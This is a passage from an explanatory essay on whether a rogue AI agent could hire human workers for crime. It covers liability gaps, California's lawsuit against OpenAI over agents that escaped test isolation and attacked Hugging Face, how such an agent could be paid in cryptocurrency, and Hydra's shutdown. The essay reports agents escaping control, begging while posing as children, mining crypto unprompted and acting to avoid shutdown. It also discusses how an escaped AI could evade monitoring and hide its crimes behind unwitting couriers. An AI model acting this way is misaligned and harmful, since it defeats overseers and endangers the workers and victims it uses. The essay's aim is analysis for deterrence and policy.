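Krook argues that with an AI there may be nobody at the top to blame. Suppose an agent has one person hire a van, another drive it to an address and a third teach someone to pick locks. All three may be innocent. The agent planned the burglary, but it is software, which the law treats as property, not as a person capable of guilt. The result is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody is to blame.

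The paper's introduction sets out three scenarios. In the first, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, such as making a lot of money, and it sets up a pyramid scheme with hired staff. In the second, nobody can identify the user or tell what the user wanted. In the third, a user directs a team of agents that recruit other agents and, eventually, people. Krook later adds a user who deliberately gets round an AI's safeguards to commit a crime, and a group of users who share control. His conclusions about criminal liability are as follows:

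| Scenario | User | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful goal, but the agent turns to crime | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User deliberately orders a crime | Liable | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several layers of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

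Krook counts the AI itself as a fourth party, which gives 20 outcomes. Someone is clearly liable in one, liable under certain conditions in ten, and not liable in nine. Five of those nine arise only because the law can't prosecute software, so the total is less alarming than it looks. Of the 15 outcomes that concern people or companies, only four end without liability.

The last column matters most for a rogue AI agent. Whatever the user and the developer knew, a worker who knew enough about the crime is guilty of it, even if the court can never try whoever gave the orders. There is no one to convict only if the workers were ignorant too. English courts require a helper to have known at least the essential facts of the offence, but they may treat deliberately avoiding those facts as knowing them. A courier paid unusually well to carry an unlabelled box between strangers might struggle to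 persuade a jury that he suspected nothing.

Krook notes that when nobody can find the user, the worker is the only identifiable human in the case, so the police will have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. Hydra's couriers were in much the same position. An AI without a body would not reduce the number of people in prison, but it might change who is imprisoned.

Jaswant Singh Chail's case shows how this can happen when the AI's part is on record. In 2021 Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it had called the plan wise and assured him that he could succeed. Under English law, very little encouragement is enough to make someone an accessory, and Krook thinks a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty. Only Chail faced the court. However, he had formed his intention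 before the conversations began, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*.

### Would the planning give it away?

A practical objection to Krook's picture is that an AI dividing a crime into innocent-looking errands generally has to work out what each worker must not learn, which requires reasoning about the crime. If its developer or user monitors that reasoning, they should be able to see the deception before any of the errands begin.

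This argument works well for agents that run under supervision, where somebody can read the plan and stop it. It is weaker for an agent that has escaped to a server no one monitors. Investigators might then see the plan only if they seized the server after the crime, when it would help explain the crime but be too late to prevent it.

An agent would also need to deceive innocent workers less than the objection assumes. Most people who take odd jobs never learn what the job is for, because they don't ask and the employer has no reason to explain. An agent that told a driver only the address and the time would look like an efficient dispatcher. It might give itself away if a worker did ask and it had to choose between an honest answer and a lie.

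The gap is also narrower than the table suggests because the table covers only criminal law. A user whose agent set up a pyramid scheme might escape prison but still have to compensate the victims, much as an employer may have to pay for harm an employee causes. Civil liability does little against an agent with no user, but it gives ordinary users a reason to monitor their agents.

### Who should answer for it

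Krook proposes to fill the gap by making more people responsible. For users, he suggests, among other things, a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. He also wants strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that have become common knowledge. He compares a user who releases an agent to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who can be held liable under English law if it escapes and hurts someone. He admits that the comparison is weaker when an agent has never behaved dangerously before, because its user may have had no way of knowing that it was dangerous.

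Krook proposes that workers have a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. A worker asked by an agent to accept a huge transfer of money, for example, would have to make enquiries first. This duty would obstruct a hidden AI more than any of Krook's other proposals, because workers would have to ask the questions most likely to expose it. But it would also fall on the people with the least power and information, some of whom earn $10 for an errand. A worker who doesn't know that the employer is an AI can't take special care because of it.

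Krook suggests judging AI developers by their company's systems and policies, so that prosecutors don't have to find an employee who intended the harm. He would add strict liability for risks to society as a whole, modeled on the rules for chemical manufacturers. Research at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law similarly proposes punishing only the people who fail to build a mechanism for obeying the law into AI agents or who delegate to them carelessly. It treats the agents themselves as capable of being deterred but not blamed.

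All of this is meant to make the people around the agent more careful before it escapes, which is a sensible use of deterrence when the agent itself may not respond to threats.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first large test of developer responsibility began in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. The agents hired no people, but they were rogue by the definition used here, at least for those two and a half days.

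California could not arrest the agents, so it pursued OpenAI. In September the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, accusing them of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

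The lawsuit does several of the things that an arrest would have done. Investigators could question OpenAI by subpoena, and the company told them about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed. But a company can also be reluctant to answer. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also objected that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

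The case may not amount to much as a punishment. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents separately would bring it to $3.5 million, which OpenAI could still afford. The state also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money, because it would affect the agents themselves, including those that have not yet done anything wrong.

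The suit also bears on Krook's table, in which the developer escapes liability when an agent unexpectedly turns to crime. California argues that the attack was foreseeable, alleging that OpenAI ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped their test environment. No court has yet ruled on this, and the claims are civil, so nobody faces prison. But each documented escape makes it harder for later developers to claim that they could not have known of the risk.

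All of this depends on a developer being in charge of the agents. OpenAI had trained these models, was running them in its own experiment and had an address in San Francisco. If a stranger downloaded an openly published model, altered it and lost control of it, the state might still discover who had trained it, but it would be much harder to show that the training had caused the harm. The company renting out the server and the person holding the parcel would be easier to find.

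## Paying people and being paid

A hidden employer needs income before it can pay its workers, and it has to pay them in something they can spend. Every transfer except cash leaves a record with someone, and companies can block the money at several points.

### Earning enough to hire anyone

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that keeps itself running by earning and spending money without human help. It pays its own way when

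expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

The formula leaves out wages, although Qu and colleagues discuss agents that hire people, including a hypothetical one that recruits contractors to distribute drugs. For an agent that uses couriers, the right-hand side of the formula would have to include their pay.

Paying people could add a lot to an agent's costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that its maker says costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would have about $32 a week left over. The former courier who spoke to Daly and Shortis earned about $535 a week, so the agent would have to save for about four months to employ him for one week. The earnings figure comes from a social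 media post and the running cost from a company describing its own product, so this only shows how thin the margin might be.

Qu and colleagues show that the parts of a self-sovereign agent exist, including wallets, rented computers and software that can do paid work, and argue that someone could combine them. They did not build such an agent, and they concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. Part of their case for caution is out of date because it relies on a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. Agents have become much more capable since then.

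For an agent, doing the work is also easier than collecting the money. In the self-published diary *I'm an AI Agent Trying to Make $10,000 in 30 Days*, an agent built five products on its first day and earned nothing. To take payments, it needed someone with a bank account and a phone that could receive security codes. The diary is partly a publicity project, but most online sellers have to meet the same requirements.

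Other agents have avoided those checks by using accounts that people set up for them. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis spent about two weeks testing an agent called Cass, which had a payment card and access to email and social media. Fry released a video about the experiment in May 2026, according to Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026). Cass designed a novelty mug and opened an online shop without being shown how, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). The team then threatened to switch it off and erase its memory if it had not sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and the Science Museum, but sold nothing. It had already run up more than $100 in usage costs while failing to buy 50 paperclips.

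Cass's accounts were under a mix of names. It had an email address under its own invented name, but signed a letter to Fry's member of Parliament with Fry's real name, according to Claw Times, a site that covers AI agents. Fry's team provided the card. Nobody has published the name on it, but the card issuer must have had a person or company on file. An investigator who traced the card would therefore have reached Fry's team, or someone close to it, however well Cass had hidden its own part.

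A company's backing does not guarantee a profit either. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Stockholm café whose AI manager had a $21,000 budget from Andon Labs. In about its first month, the café took $5,700 in sales, while the agent spent more than $16,000, including setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves.

An agent might try to get money without selling anything. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that begged people for $20 and said they would otherwise be shut down, sometimes while posing as children. But an agent has to tell potential donors where to send the money, and they can pass that information on to the police. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining needs no customers, but it uses a lot of computing power,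 which the computers' owner may notice.

### A wallet without a name

Banks check the identity of their account holders. A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a secret key, a very long number that any computer can generate in a moment. Anyone who has the key can authorise payments from the matching address, because the network checks the digital signature, not who made it. Qu and colleagues argue that agents would depend on such wallets because, without a personal identity, they would find ordinary banking difficult.

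An AI may need cryptocurrency to hold money at all, whereas a human criminal with a bank account may use it for secrecy.

Holding a wallet key also makes the money easy to lose. In her experiment, Fry posed as an engineer called George and told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave her its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. If a wallet key had been among them, any reader could have emptied the wallet, and no bank could have reversed the payment.

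Agents that do hold cryptocurrency have made mistakes of this kind. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, mention one that sent $100,000 to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. Another sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public *ledger*, which lists the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. Thousands of computers keep copies, and nobody can delete an entry. The ledger doesn't contain names, so an investigator first has to connect one address to a known person or business. The investigator can then read every payment into and out of that address and look for other addresses that someone has already identified.

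Researchers from the Russian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, did this without police powers. They posed as an electronics exporter and asked a payment firm how it could pay them. The firm gave them a wallet address, which was enough to look up the wallet's whole history on the ledger. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) reports that the address had received money from Garantex, a Russian exchange under American sanctions, and had handled more than $112 million in hundreds of transactions. But such a link shows only that money moved between two addresses, not that the same people controlled both or knew what the payment was for.

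The ledger also helps investigators exploit a shared wallet, the hub described earlier. If one address pays 40 couriers, an investigator who finds the payment on one courier's phone can look up the other 39 on the ledger.

### Where the names come in

Most landlords and supermarkets do not take cryptocurrency, so a worker paid in it usually has to convert it into ordinary money through a firm called an *exchange*. In many countries, exchanges have to carry out *identity checks* under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Marino and Juels see these conversion points as the main places where governments can exert control, because the network itself has no manager they could give orders to.

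The ledger shows coins arriving at an exchange, but the exchange's private records show which customer they belonged to and where the money went next. Investigators have to get those records by asking for them, obtaining a court order or seizing them.

An AI has an advantage here over a drug shop's owner, who eventually wants a flat or a car and has to convert some of the profits into ordinary money. An AI mainly needs computing, and Qu and colleagues name services that already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency. The AI might never need to use an exchange, but its workers would. The exchange's identity checks would then reveal the worker's name and the employer's address on the ledger, but not who controls that address.

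| Transfer | What is recorded | Who holds the record | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer pays the AI by card | Both accounts, the amount and the time | Banks, card company and payment processor | Any of them |
| A customer pays the AI in Bitcoin | Both addresses, the amount and the time | Anyone with a copy of the ledger | Nobody, in practice |
| The AI pays a worker in a stablecoin | Both addresses, the amount and the time | Anyone with a copy of the ledger | The company that issues the coin |
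| The AI pays for computing | The payment and the machines it rents | The seller | The seller |
| A worker converts wages | The worker's identity, bank details and deposits | The exchange and the bank | Either of them |
| A worker receives hidden cash | Nothing on the ledger, but perhaps messages and photographs | Workers and messaging companies | Anyone who finds the cash first |

RentAHuman uses ordinary cards and bank transfers, so its workers can spend their wages immediately. But the payment firms can stop a transfer at once, and the site can identify the account that ordered the work.

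### How Hydra's sellers got their money out

Hydra's accounts show that identity checks may be of little use to an investigator in the wrong country. Flashpoint's *Investigating Hydra* summarises research that the security company published in 2021 with Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Besides meeting the minimum sales and balance requirements described earlier, sellers had to convert their earnings into rubles. They could use only a few exchanges and payment services, all based wholly or mainly in Russia and friendly Eastern European countries. Flashpoint dates these controls to July 2018 or earlier.

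Foreign analysts could still see that the vast majority of the funds leaving buyers' and sellers' accounts went to Russia. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market* reports that researchers calculated that 86 per cent of the illicit Bitcoin Russian exchanges received directly in 2019 came from Hydra. The Block's *US sanctions world's largest darknet market and linked Russian crypto exchange* adds that Hydra's wallets connected fairly smoothly to ordinary Russian payment services such as Qiwi.

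But analysts in Washington could not order a Moscow payment service to open its files. The Russian police could reach the companies that might have known the sellers' names, but they had little interest in the sellers. A rule that forced sellers to deal with payment companies could therefore also protect them. OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, concluded that taking profits in rubles made the sellers particularly hard to track.

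Because the rule was inconvenient, some sellers looked for other ways to get paid. According to the same research, quoted by OCCRP, couriers buried cash for sellers to dig up, much as buyers dug up drugs. These payments left no record on the ledger, but cash was even easier for a courier to steal than a master stash, since a thief doesn't have to sell it. The research also found that criminals paid for access to established seller accounts, so the person using an account was not always the one who had opened it.

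### Stablecoins and the freeze on Garantex

A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. That makes it better suited to wages than Bitcoin, because a worker's pay will probably be worth the same next week. But unlike Bitcoin, a stablecoin has a company that controls the program behind it. The issuer can add an address to a blocked list without knowing who owns it. The program then rejects any transfer from that address, even though the owner still has the key and the balance is still visible on the ledger.

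Tracing and freezing work well together. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cyber Scam Organization Disrupted Through Seizure of Nearly $9M in Crypto* (2023) describes how American investigators followed money from romance and investment scams, which had exploited more than 70 people, to cryptocurrency addresses and seized nearly $9 million in Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.

Garantex, a much larger target, was first registered in Estonia but operated mostly from Moscow and St Petersburg. Estonia withdrew its licence in February 2022 after finding that it had seriously weak controls and links to wallets that criminals used. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Garantex and Hydra on 5 April 2022, the same day German police closed Hydra and seized Bitcoin along with its servers. The Treasury linked more than $100 million of Garantex's transactions to criminals and darknet markets, including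 about $2.6 million from Hydra.

The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with either business and required them to block any of its property they held. The Treasury also published more than 100 of Hydra's addresses so that other companies could recognise them. But the sanctions did not shut down Garantex, a foreign exchange, which kept operating for almost three years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, the exchange processed at least $96 billion between April 2019 and March 2025. Prosecutors allege that it kept changing its addresses so that American exchanges would not recognise them.

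They also allege that when Russian police asked about an account belonging to Aleksandr Mira Serda, one of Garantex's founders, Garantex replied that the account was unverified, although it had his identity documents on file. It did give the police identifying details for other customers. If so, the checks that failed to expose a founder could still have exposed an ordinary courier who cashed his wages there.

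In early March 2025 Tether, which issues the stablecoin of the same name, blocked wallets on the Russian crypto exchange Garantex that held more than 2.5 billion rubles, or about $28 million. Garantex then suspended all its services, including withdrawals, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). The next day American agents seized its web addresses, and German and Finnish police seized its servers. The American authorities had already obtained copies of its customer and accounting databases. They also froze more than $26 million, which may overlap with the money Tether blocked.

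Garantex had been handling an average of about $44 million a day, so $26 million was a little over half a day's turnover, yet the exchange stopped trading at once. An exchange that can't pay out soon loses its customers, however much money it has handled. An AI with one wallet and 40 workers waiting for wages would be in a similar position if it lost access to the wallet.

The United States charged two men, Aleksej Besciokov and Mira Serda, with running Garantex. Besciokov died in an Indian jail in August 2025 while awaiting extradition, ICIJ reported. Mira Serda was still at large that month, and the US government was offering up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

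Willkie also says that Garantex reportedly moved its customers and funds to Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan. Grinex denies any connection to Garantex. On 14 August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Grinex, three Garantex executives and six associated companies. Mayer Brown's *Russia Ukraine Sanctions Update Month of August 2025* (2025) lists these sanctions with the renewed measures against Garantex. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, cites the Financial Times in reporting that roughly $9.3 billion passed through Grinex in four months. That is about $2.3 billion a month, compared with an average of $1.35 billion at Garantex, though both figures count the same money each time it moves.

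That money moved in A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the ruble, whose issuer had no reason to help Washington. Protos' *Has Garantex-linked Grinex dodged sanctions to move $6 billion?* cites Financial Times research that found almost 34 billion tokens, worth over $400 million, disappeared after the sanctions and came back as new ones, apparently to obscure their link to Grinex. The issuer's control over the coin seems to have helped Grinex, whereas Tether had used its control over its own coin to block an exchange's wallets.

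Governments responded by widening the ban. *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, records that the European Union prohibited all transactions in A7A5 in October 2025 and that Britain extended its own sanctions in May 2026. Grinex had already halted operations in April 2026 after what it described as a $13 million theft.

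### Could a program pay the workers?

Marino and Juels also worry about *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain that can hold money and release it automatically when certain conditions are met. Normally nobody, including the creator, can alter or delete such a program. Workers who doubted that an anonymous employer would pay them could see that the money was there and that the employer could not take it back. Unlike a Hydra shop's offers, the offer might even remain open after the authorities had shut down the AI that made it.

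A smart contract can check whether a payment has arrived on the ledger, but not whether a parcel is behind a radiator. Someone has to report that the parcel is there, and both the worker and the employer have to trust that report. Like escrow, automatic payment would do little to protect an employer whose goods the worker was holding. The contract would also publish its balance and the ledger address of everyone it had paid.

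The paper contains no experiment. The incidents it describes show that agents already hold, earn and lose cryptocurrency, but none involves an agent hiding its identity or hiring a criminal. Marino and Juels argue that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency creates entirely new kinds of harm, because transactions are hard to stop, reverse or attribute. They acknowledge the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes committed by software instead of people, but reply that agents can operate at great scale and may pursue goals nobody gave them. For a hidden employer, the objection seems at least partly right. Hydra's shops paid anonymously for years without AI, and an AI would depend on the same exchanges and stablecoin issuers to pay its workers.

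Marino and Juels suggest testing agents for these abilities before release, requiring human approval for unusual payments, and building off switches into the contracts agents create. The first two work only if someone supervises the agent or a platform can interrupt it. An agent that had already escaped could write a contract with no off switch.

### Does payment always give the principal away?

The Treasury said in 2022 that criminals often wrongly believe cryptocurrency to be anonymous and untraceable. But investigators who can trace a payment may still not be able to identify the person behind it. They have to follow the money to a company that records its customers' identities, the record has to be accurate, and the company has to hand it over. Much depends on whether the company cooperates. If, to use invented figures, the chances of these three steps were 90, 80 and 50 per cent, investigators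 would get a name 36 per cent of the time. If the company almost never answered foreign requests, and the last figure fell to 5 per cent, they would get one less than 4 per cent of the time.

Hydra is the largest counterexample. More than $5 billion passed through it on a public ledger, and analysts could describe the flow in detail, yet most of its shop owners have never been publicly identified. The alleged theft from Grinex is a smaller counterexample, and weaker evidence, because the only account of the theft comes from Grinex itself, which was under sanctions and may have wanted an excuse to close. Grinex had a strong reason to trace its missing money, but it blamed unnamed foreign intelligence services, and DL News' *How crypto exchange Grinex shuttering poses ‘serious damage’* identifies no culprit.

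A payment that investigators can't trace at first can also become traceable later. Researchers at Transparency International found a website with leaked Garantex files from 2021 to 2024, including scanned identity documents and transaction logs. Someone who cashed out there in 2021 may have been safe while Garantex kept its files private. Once they leaked, anyone could compare them with a ledger that still showed the old payments. An AI that planned to operate for years would risk a similar leak from any exchange its workers had ever used.

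Stopping a payment doesn't always require tracing it. The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026) reports that KuCoin was the third major exchange to announce such restrictions in October 2026. The exchange shut out everyone in both countries without having to decide whose money was criminal. Tracing isn't always enough, either, since the American government knew a great deal about Garantex's transactions in 2022 but could not stop them until 2025.

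For a human principal, being traced is usually worse than having payments blocked, because it can lead to prison. For an AI, blocked payments might be the greater threat. Its workers would leave if their wages stopped, and it could not easily get the money back. An honest customer whose balance is frozen can complain and prove who they are, but a hidden AI would have to send someone to do it or lie to staff whose job is to check identities.

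Even if a rogue AI never converted cryptocurrency into dollars, it would have to pay for the computers it runs on or use someone else's without permission. It can't pass that bill on to its workers. A company that rents out computers may not know its customer's real name, but it knows which machines the payment is for.

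## Servers, accounts and recruitment channels, and what Hydra's shutdown shows

Hydra needed servers for its website, and it rented them in Germany. In Russia, police arrested couriers year after year. Daly and Shortis describe officers who patrol popular hiding places or wait on the edge of a city for people with shovels. The shops hired replacements, and Daly and Shortis conclude that mass arrests of couriers have no impact on the trade.

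On the morning of 5 April 2022, German police, working with American agencies, seized Hydra's servers and Bitcoin wallets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Investigation Leads to Shutdown of Largest Online Darknet Marketplace*. They took 55 servers and 543 bitcoins, which CyberScoop valued at more than $25 million (about €23 million). Hydra's estimated turnover in 2021 was $1.7 billion, so the bitcoins were worth about five days of trade. Losing the servers did far more damage. Every shop depended on these central servers, so seizing them closed the market while the couriers were still at work.

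### The man who rented the servers

American prosecutors charged Dmitry Pavlov, a 30-year-old Russian, on the same day. The indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Olegovich Pavlov* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), alleges that Pavlov had run a company called Promservice since November 2015 and that it leased dozens of servers for Hydra. Promservice also traded as Hosting Company Full Drive and 4x4host.ru.

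Much of the evidence consists of ordinary business records. A data centre sent monthly invoices to an email account registered to Full Drive, for €10,038.53 in March 2021 and €9,814.67 in July. Pavlov logged in to that account at least 500 times between October 2020 and June 2021, about twice a day. He also repeatedly received cryptocurrency payments from Hydra's wallets. If the data centre's invoices covered all of Hydra's servers, Hydra spent less than a hundredth of one per cent of its turnover on servers.

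The indictment does not describe how investigators found the servers, but none of the evidence in it comes from a courier. In the one drug purchase it describes, the seller used the mail instead of a dead drop. The seller sent about five grams of methamphetamine from Ukraine in September 2020 to an undercover agent's post office box in San Francisco, and the package took seven weeks to arrive. In November 2021, agents also put a small amount of Bitcoin through Hydra's money-laundering service.

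Pavlov told the BBC's Russian service that his company only rented out servers and did not administer any sites. A Moscow court ordered his detention on 11 April 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Arrests Alleged Co-Founder of World's Largest Darknet Marketplace* (2022). At his trial, he instead described the cryptocurrency in his wallets as a salary and bonuses for maintaining Hydra's servers, according to a report by the newspaper Izvestia cited in Alper's *Russian Investigators 'Seized $8.2M Worth of Crypto from Hydra Darknet Server Chief'* (2025). Prosecutors put his pay at about 15 million rubles a year, but he had kept the coins in the hope that their price would rise, and they were worth 649 million rubles when investigators seized them.

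Hydra's managers also sent Pavlov bags of cash to cover the servers, which cost 1.5 to 2 million rubles a month, according to Izvestia. The cash left no record on the public ledger, but the bill it paid had a customer's name on it.

That name would not have led straight to the right person. According to court papers cited by RT (2026), a Russian state outlet, Pavlov confirmed that Hydra's managers at first leased internet addresses he had obtained from Promservice, where his father was general director. The court decided that the father ran the company in name only and knew nothing of his son's crimes. A data centre that checked its customer's documents would have found a real company with a real but innocent director.

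Pavlov was a kind of cutout, because the invoices led to him and not to Hydra's founders. Insulation, as defined earlier, has to keep the principal from being exposed or disabled. Pavlov may have helped keep the founders from being exposed, since Russian police did not arrest one for another two years, but he could not stop the German police from disabling the platform.

### The wrong founder and the right one

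In December 2024 a Russian court sentenced Stanislav Moiseyev to life in prison and 15 accomplices to between eight and 23 years. Prosecutors had not publicly linked Moiseyev to Hydra. The Moscow Times' *Russia Sentences Alleged Founder of Hydra Darknet Market to Life in Prison* (2024) attributed the claim that he founded it to the Russian news agencies TASS and Interfax, which cited anonymous law enforcement sources. The claim was reported around the world, but it fits poorly with the prosecutors' dates. They said his group operated from 2015 to October 2018, while Hydra ran until 2022.

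ForkLog's *Founder of Hydra Store Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Russia* described Moiseyev as the founder of a shop on Hydra, which was much closer to the truth. Meduza's *Alexey Baykov, co-founder of Hydra, the world’s largest online drug market* (2026) explains that he was one of the leaders of XTC, a major seller on the platform. His case had reached court in 2021, well before anyone was arrested in the Hydra case, and a mistake by the court's press office led to him being identified as the creator of the whole market. His sentence was reduced to 23 years in December 2025.

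The corrected story is more useful here because it concerns XTC, a shop with the same division of labour as the ones described earlier. According to The Record's *Russia delivers historic life sentence to suspected founder of darknet marketplace* (2024), prosecutors said that several dozen members of the group knew each other only by their usernames. They communicated through messaging apps or through websites on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. This did not protect XTC once investigators decided to dismantle it. Police found laboratories in suspects' homes and seized nearly a tonne of drugs, and 16 people, including a leader, were convicted.

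Police arrested one of Hydra's actual creators, Alexey Baykov, in spring 2024 at his home in Moscow, a flat in his partner's name. They seized cash and cryptocurrency worth more than 300 million rubles. On 17 November 2026 a court in Perm convicted him of creating a criminal organisation, laundering money and aiding more than 500 drug offences. Prosecutors had asked for 18 years, but Baykov had made a plea deal and received ten. Meduza notes that Russian courts usually give this kind of sentence to low-level dealers. One courier mentioned earlier, whom police caught at age 18, received 13 years.

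The case went to Perm because many of the hidden packages in the file had turned up in one district of the city. So the courier arrests did contribute to the case. Investigators could not have learned Baykov's name from a hidden package, but once they had it, such packages seem to have been the basis for many of the 500 offences.

Hydra also had a large staff who knew more than any courier. Kommersant (2026) lists 15 units in the organisation, including a finance section, IT departments, a security service and a personnel department, and reports that it had about a million anonymous cryptocurrency accounts. Courts have also continued to convict people lower in the organisation. In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Tatarstan sentenced 13 people for their part in Hydra's business in that region (Tatar-inform, 2026).

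### The markets that replaced it

Hydra's closure hit the trade hard at first. Researchers cited by The Record found that the revenue of all darknet markets fell from $2.6 billion in 2021 to $1.3 billion in 2022, largely because of it. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, supplied Daly and Shortis with each market's share of the money reaching darknet markets worldwide in 2023. Russian markets took about $1.5 billion and Western ones about $80 million, which gives these approximate revenues:

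| Market | Share of the world total | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | 36% | $570 million |
| Kraken | 27% | $430 million |
| Blacksprut | 17% | $270 million |
| OMG! OMG! | 10% | $160 million |
| Solaris | 3% | $50 million |
| Other Russian markets | 2% | $30 million |
| All Western markets | 5% | $80 million |

TRM Labs counts only the payments it could trace, so the true totals are probably higher. Even so, the Russian markets together received almost 90% of what Hydra alone received in 2021. The worldwide total of about $1.6 billion was still well below the 2021 total of $2.6 billion.

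What happened next is less clear. Alper quotes Chainalysis, another tracing company, as finding that sales on Russian markets rose by 68 per cent in 2024 while sales on darknet markets worldwide fell by 15 per cent. These figures can't both be right if Russian markets had 95 per cent of the total, because they require a Russian share of no more than about half before the rise. Either the two companies are measuring different things, or the 68 per cent refers to only some of the Russian markets.

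The trade outlived Hydra. Many shops moved to the new markets and kept trading, and a customer in Moscow may have noticed little change. But Hydra's founders lost their servers, their commission and a name that had taken seven years to build. Baykov was waiting to be sent to a penal colony while other people collected the shops' fees.

Drug markets come back because demand remains and thousands of people know how to run a shop. Nobody would continue a rogue AI's project after its servers had gone unless it had human partners who wanted the same thing, so the resilience of the Russian drug trade is not good evidence that a hidden AI would be resilient. The nearest equivalent to new shop owners would be other copies of the AI. A human founder gains nothing when a rival replaces him, but a copy that shares the original's goals might continue its project if it had money and a computer to run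 on.

### How hard did anyone look?

Hydra operated for almost seven years. This may be because its couriers knew so little, or because the Russian authorities made little effort to reach the people at the top.

The dates support this. American and German investigations began in August 2021, according to The Moscow Times, and German police seized the servers eight months later. The undercover purchase shows that American agents were interested by September 2020, so 19 months might be a fairer figure. Either period is short compared with the time Russian police had spent on couriers. German police did, however, describe the technical work of finding the servers as extremely complex.

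The founders were not far away, either. Baykov was living in a Moscow apartment complex where the wife of another alleged founder also owns a home, and the Moscow police detained Pavlov within a week of the American charges. The view mentioned earlier, that the platforms' key staff live abroad, may still be true of Hydra's successors.

Corruption could be part of the reason. Before Baykov's sentencing, someone anonymously leaked confidential records from his case to the darknet and accused him of paying 600 million rubles in bribes to law enforcement officers. The accusation may be false, but this kind of protection does exist in Russia. Krebs on Security (2024) describes an officer of the FSB, the Russian security service, who was sentenced to nine years for taking a $1.7 million bribe to ignore a gang that hacked online shops and sold stolen payment cards. Daly and Shortis add that a senior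 anti-drug detective was arrested in June 2024 over bribes from a dealer, and that officials have sometimes run online drug shops themselves.

Security experts told The Moscow Times that Russia had been investigating Hydra since its foundation, so its failure to close the market may have been due more to a lack of skill than to unwillingness. The servers were abroad, where Russian police had little help. The government had also disbanded its specialist drug agency and left the work to the interior ministry.

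Still, the courier system does little to explain how the platform itself survived, because couriers worked for individual shops. Even a courier who knew everything about his shop, including the owner's home address, could not have told police who was renting servers in Germany. Tor and Pavlov's company hid Hydra's founders, and it seems the police rarely looked for them. For shop owners, it is harder to tell how much protection came from the courier system and how much from the lack of police effort. The XTC case suggests that a determined investigation could succeed, though XTC was only one shop among thousands.

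An AI operation that alarmed several governments at once would probably draw the kind of attention Hydra received in its last eight months, so Hydra's seven years are a poor guide to how long such an operation would last.

### Could police seize an AI's servers?

The same reasoning that ended Hydra can be turned into an argument about AI. It rests on three claims:

1. A rogue AI must run on hardware.
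2. Investigators can find that hardware.
3. They can stop it before copies are running elsewhere.

If all three hold, the couriers hardly matter. However well an AI hid behind them, it would have the same weak spot as Hydra.

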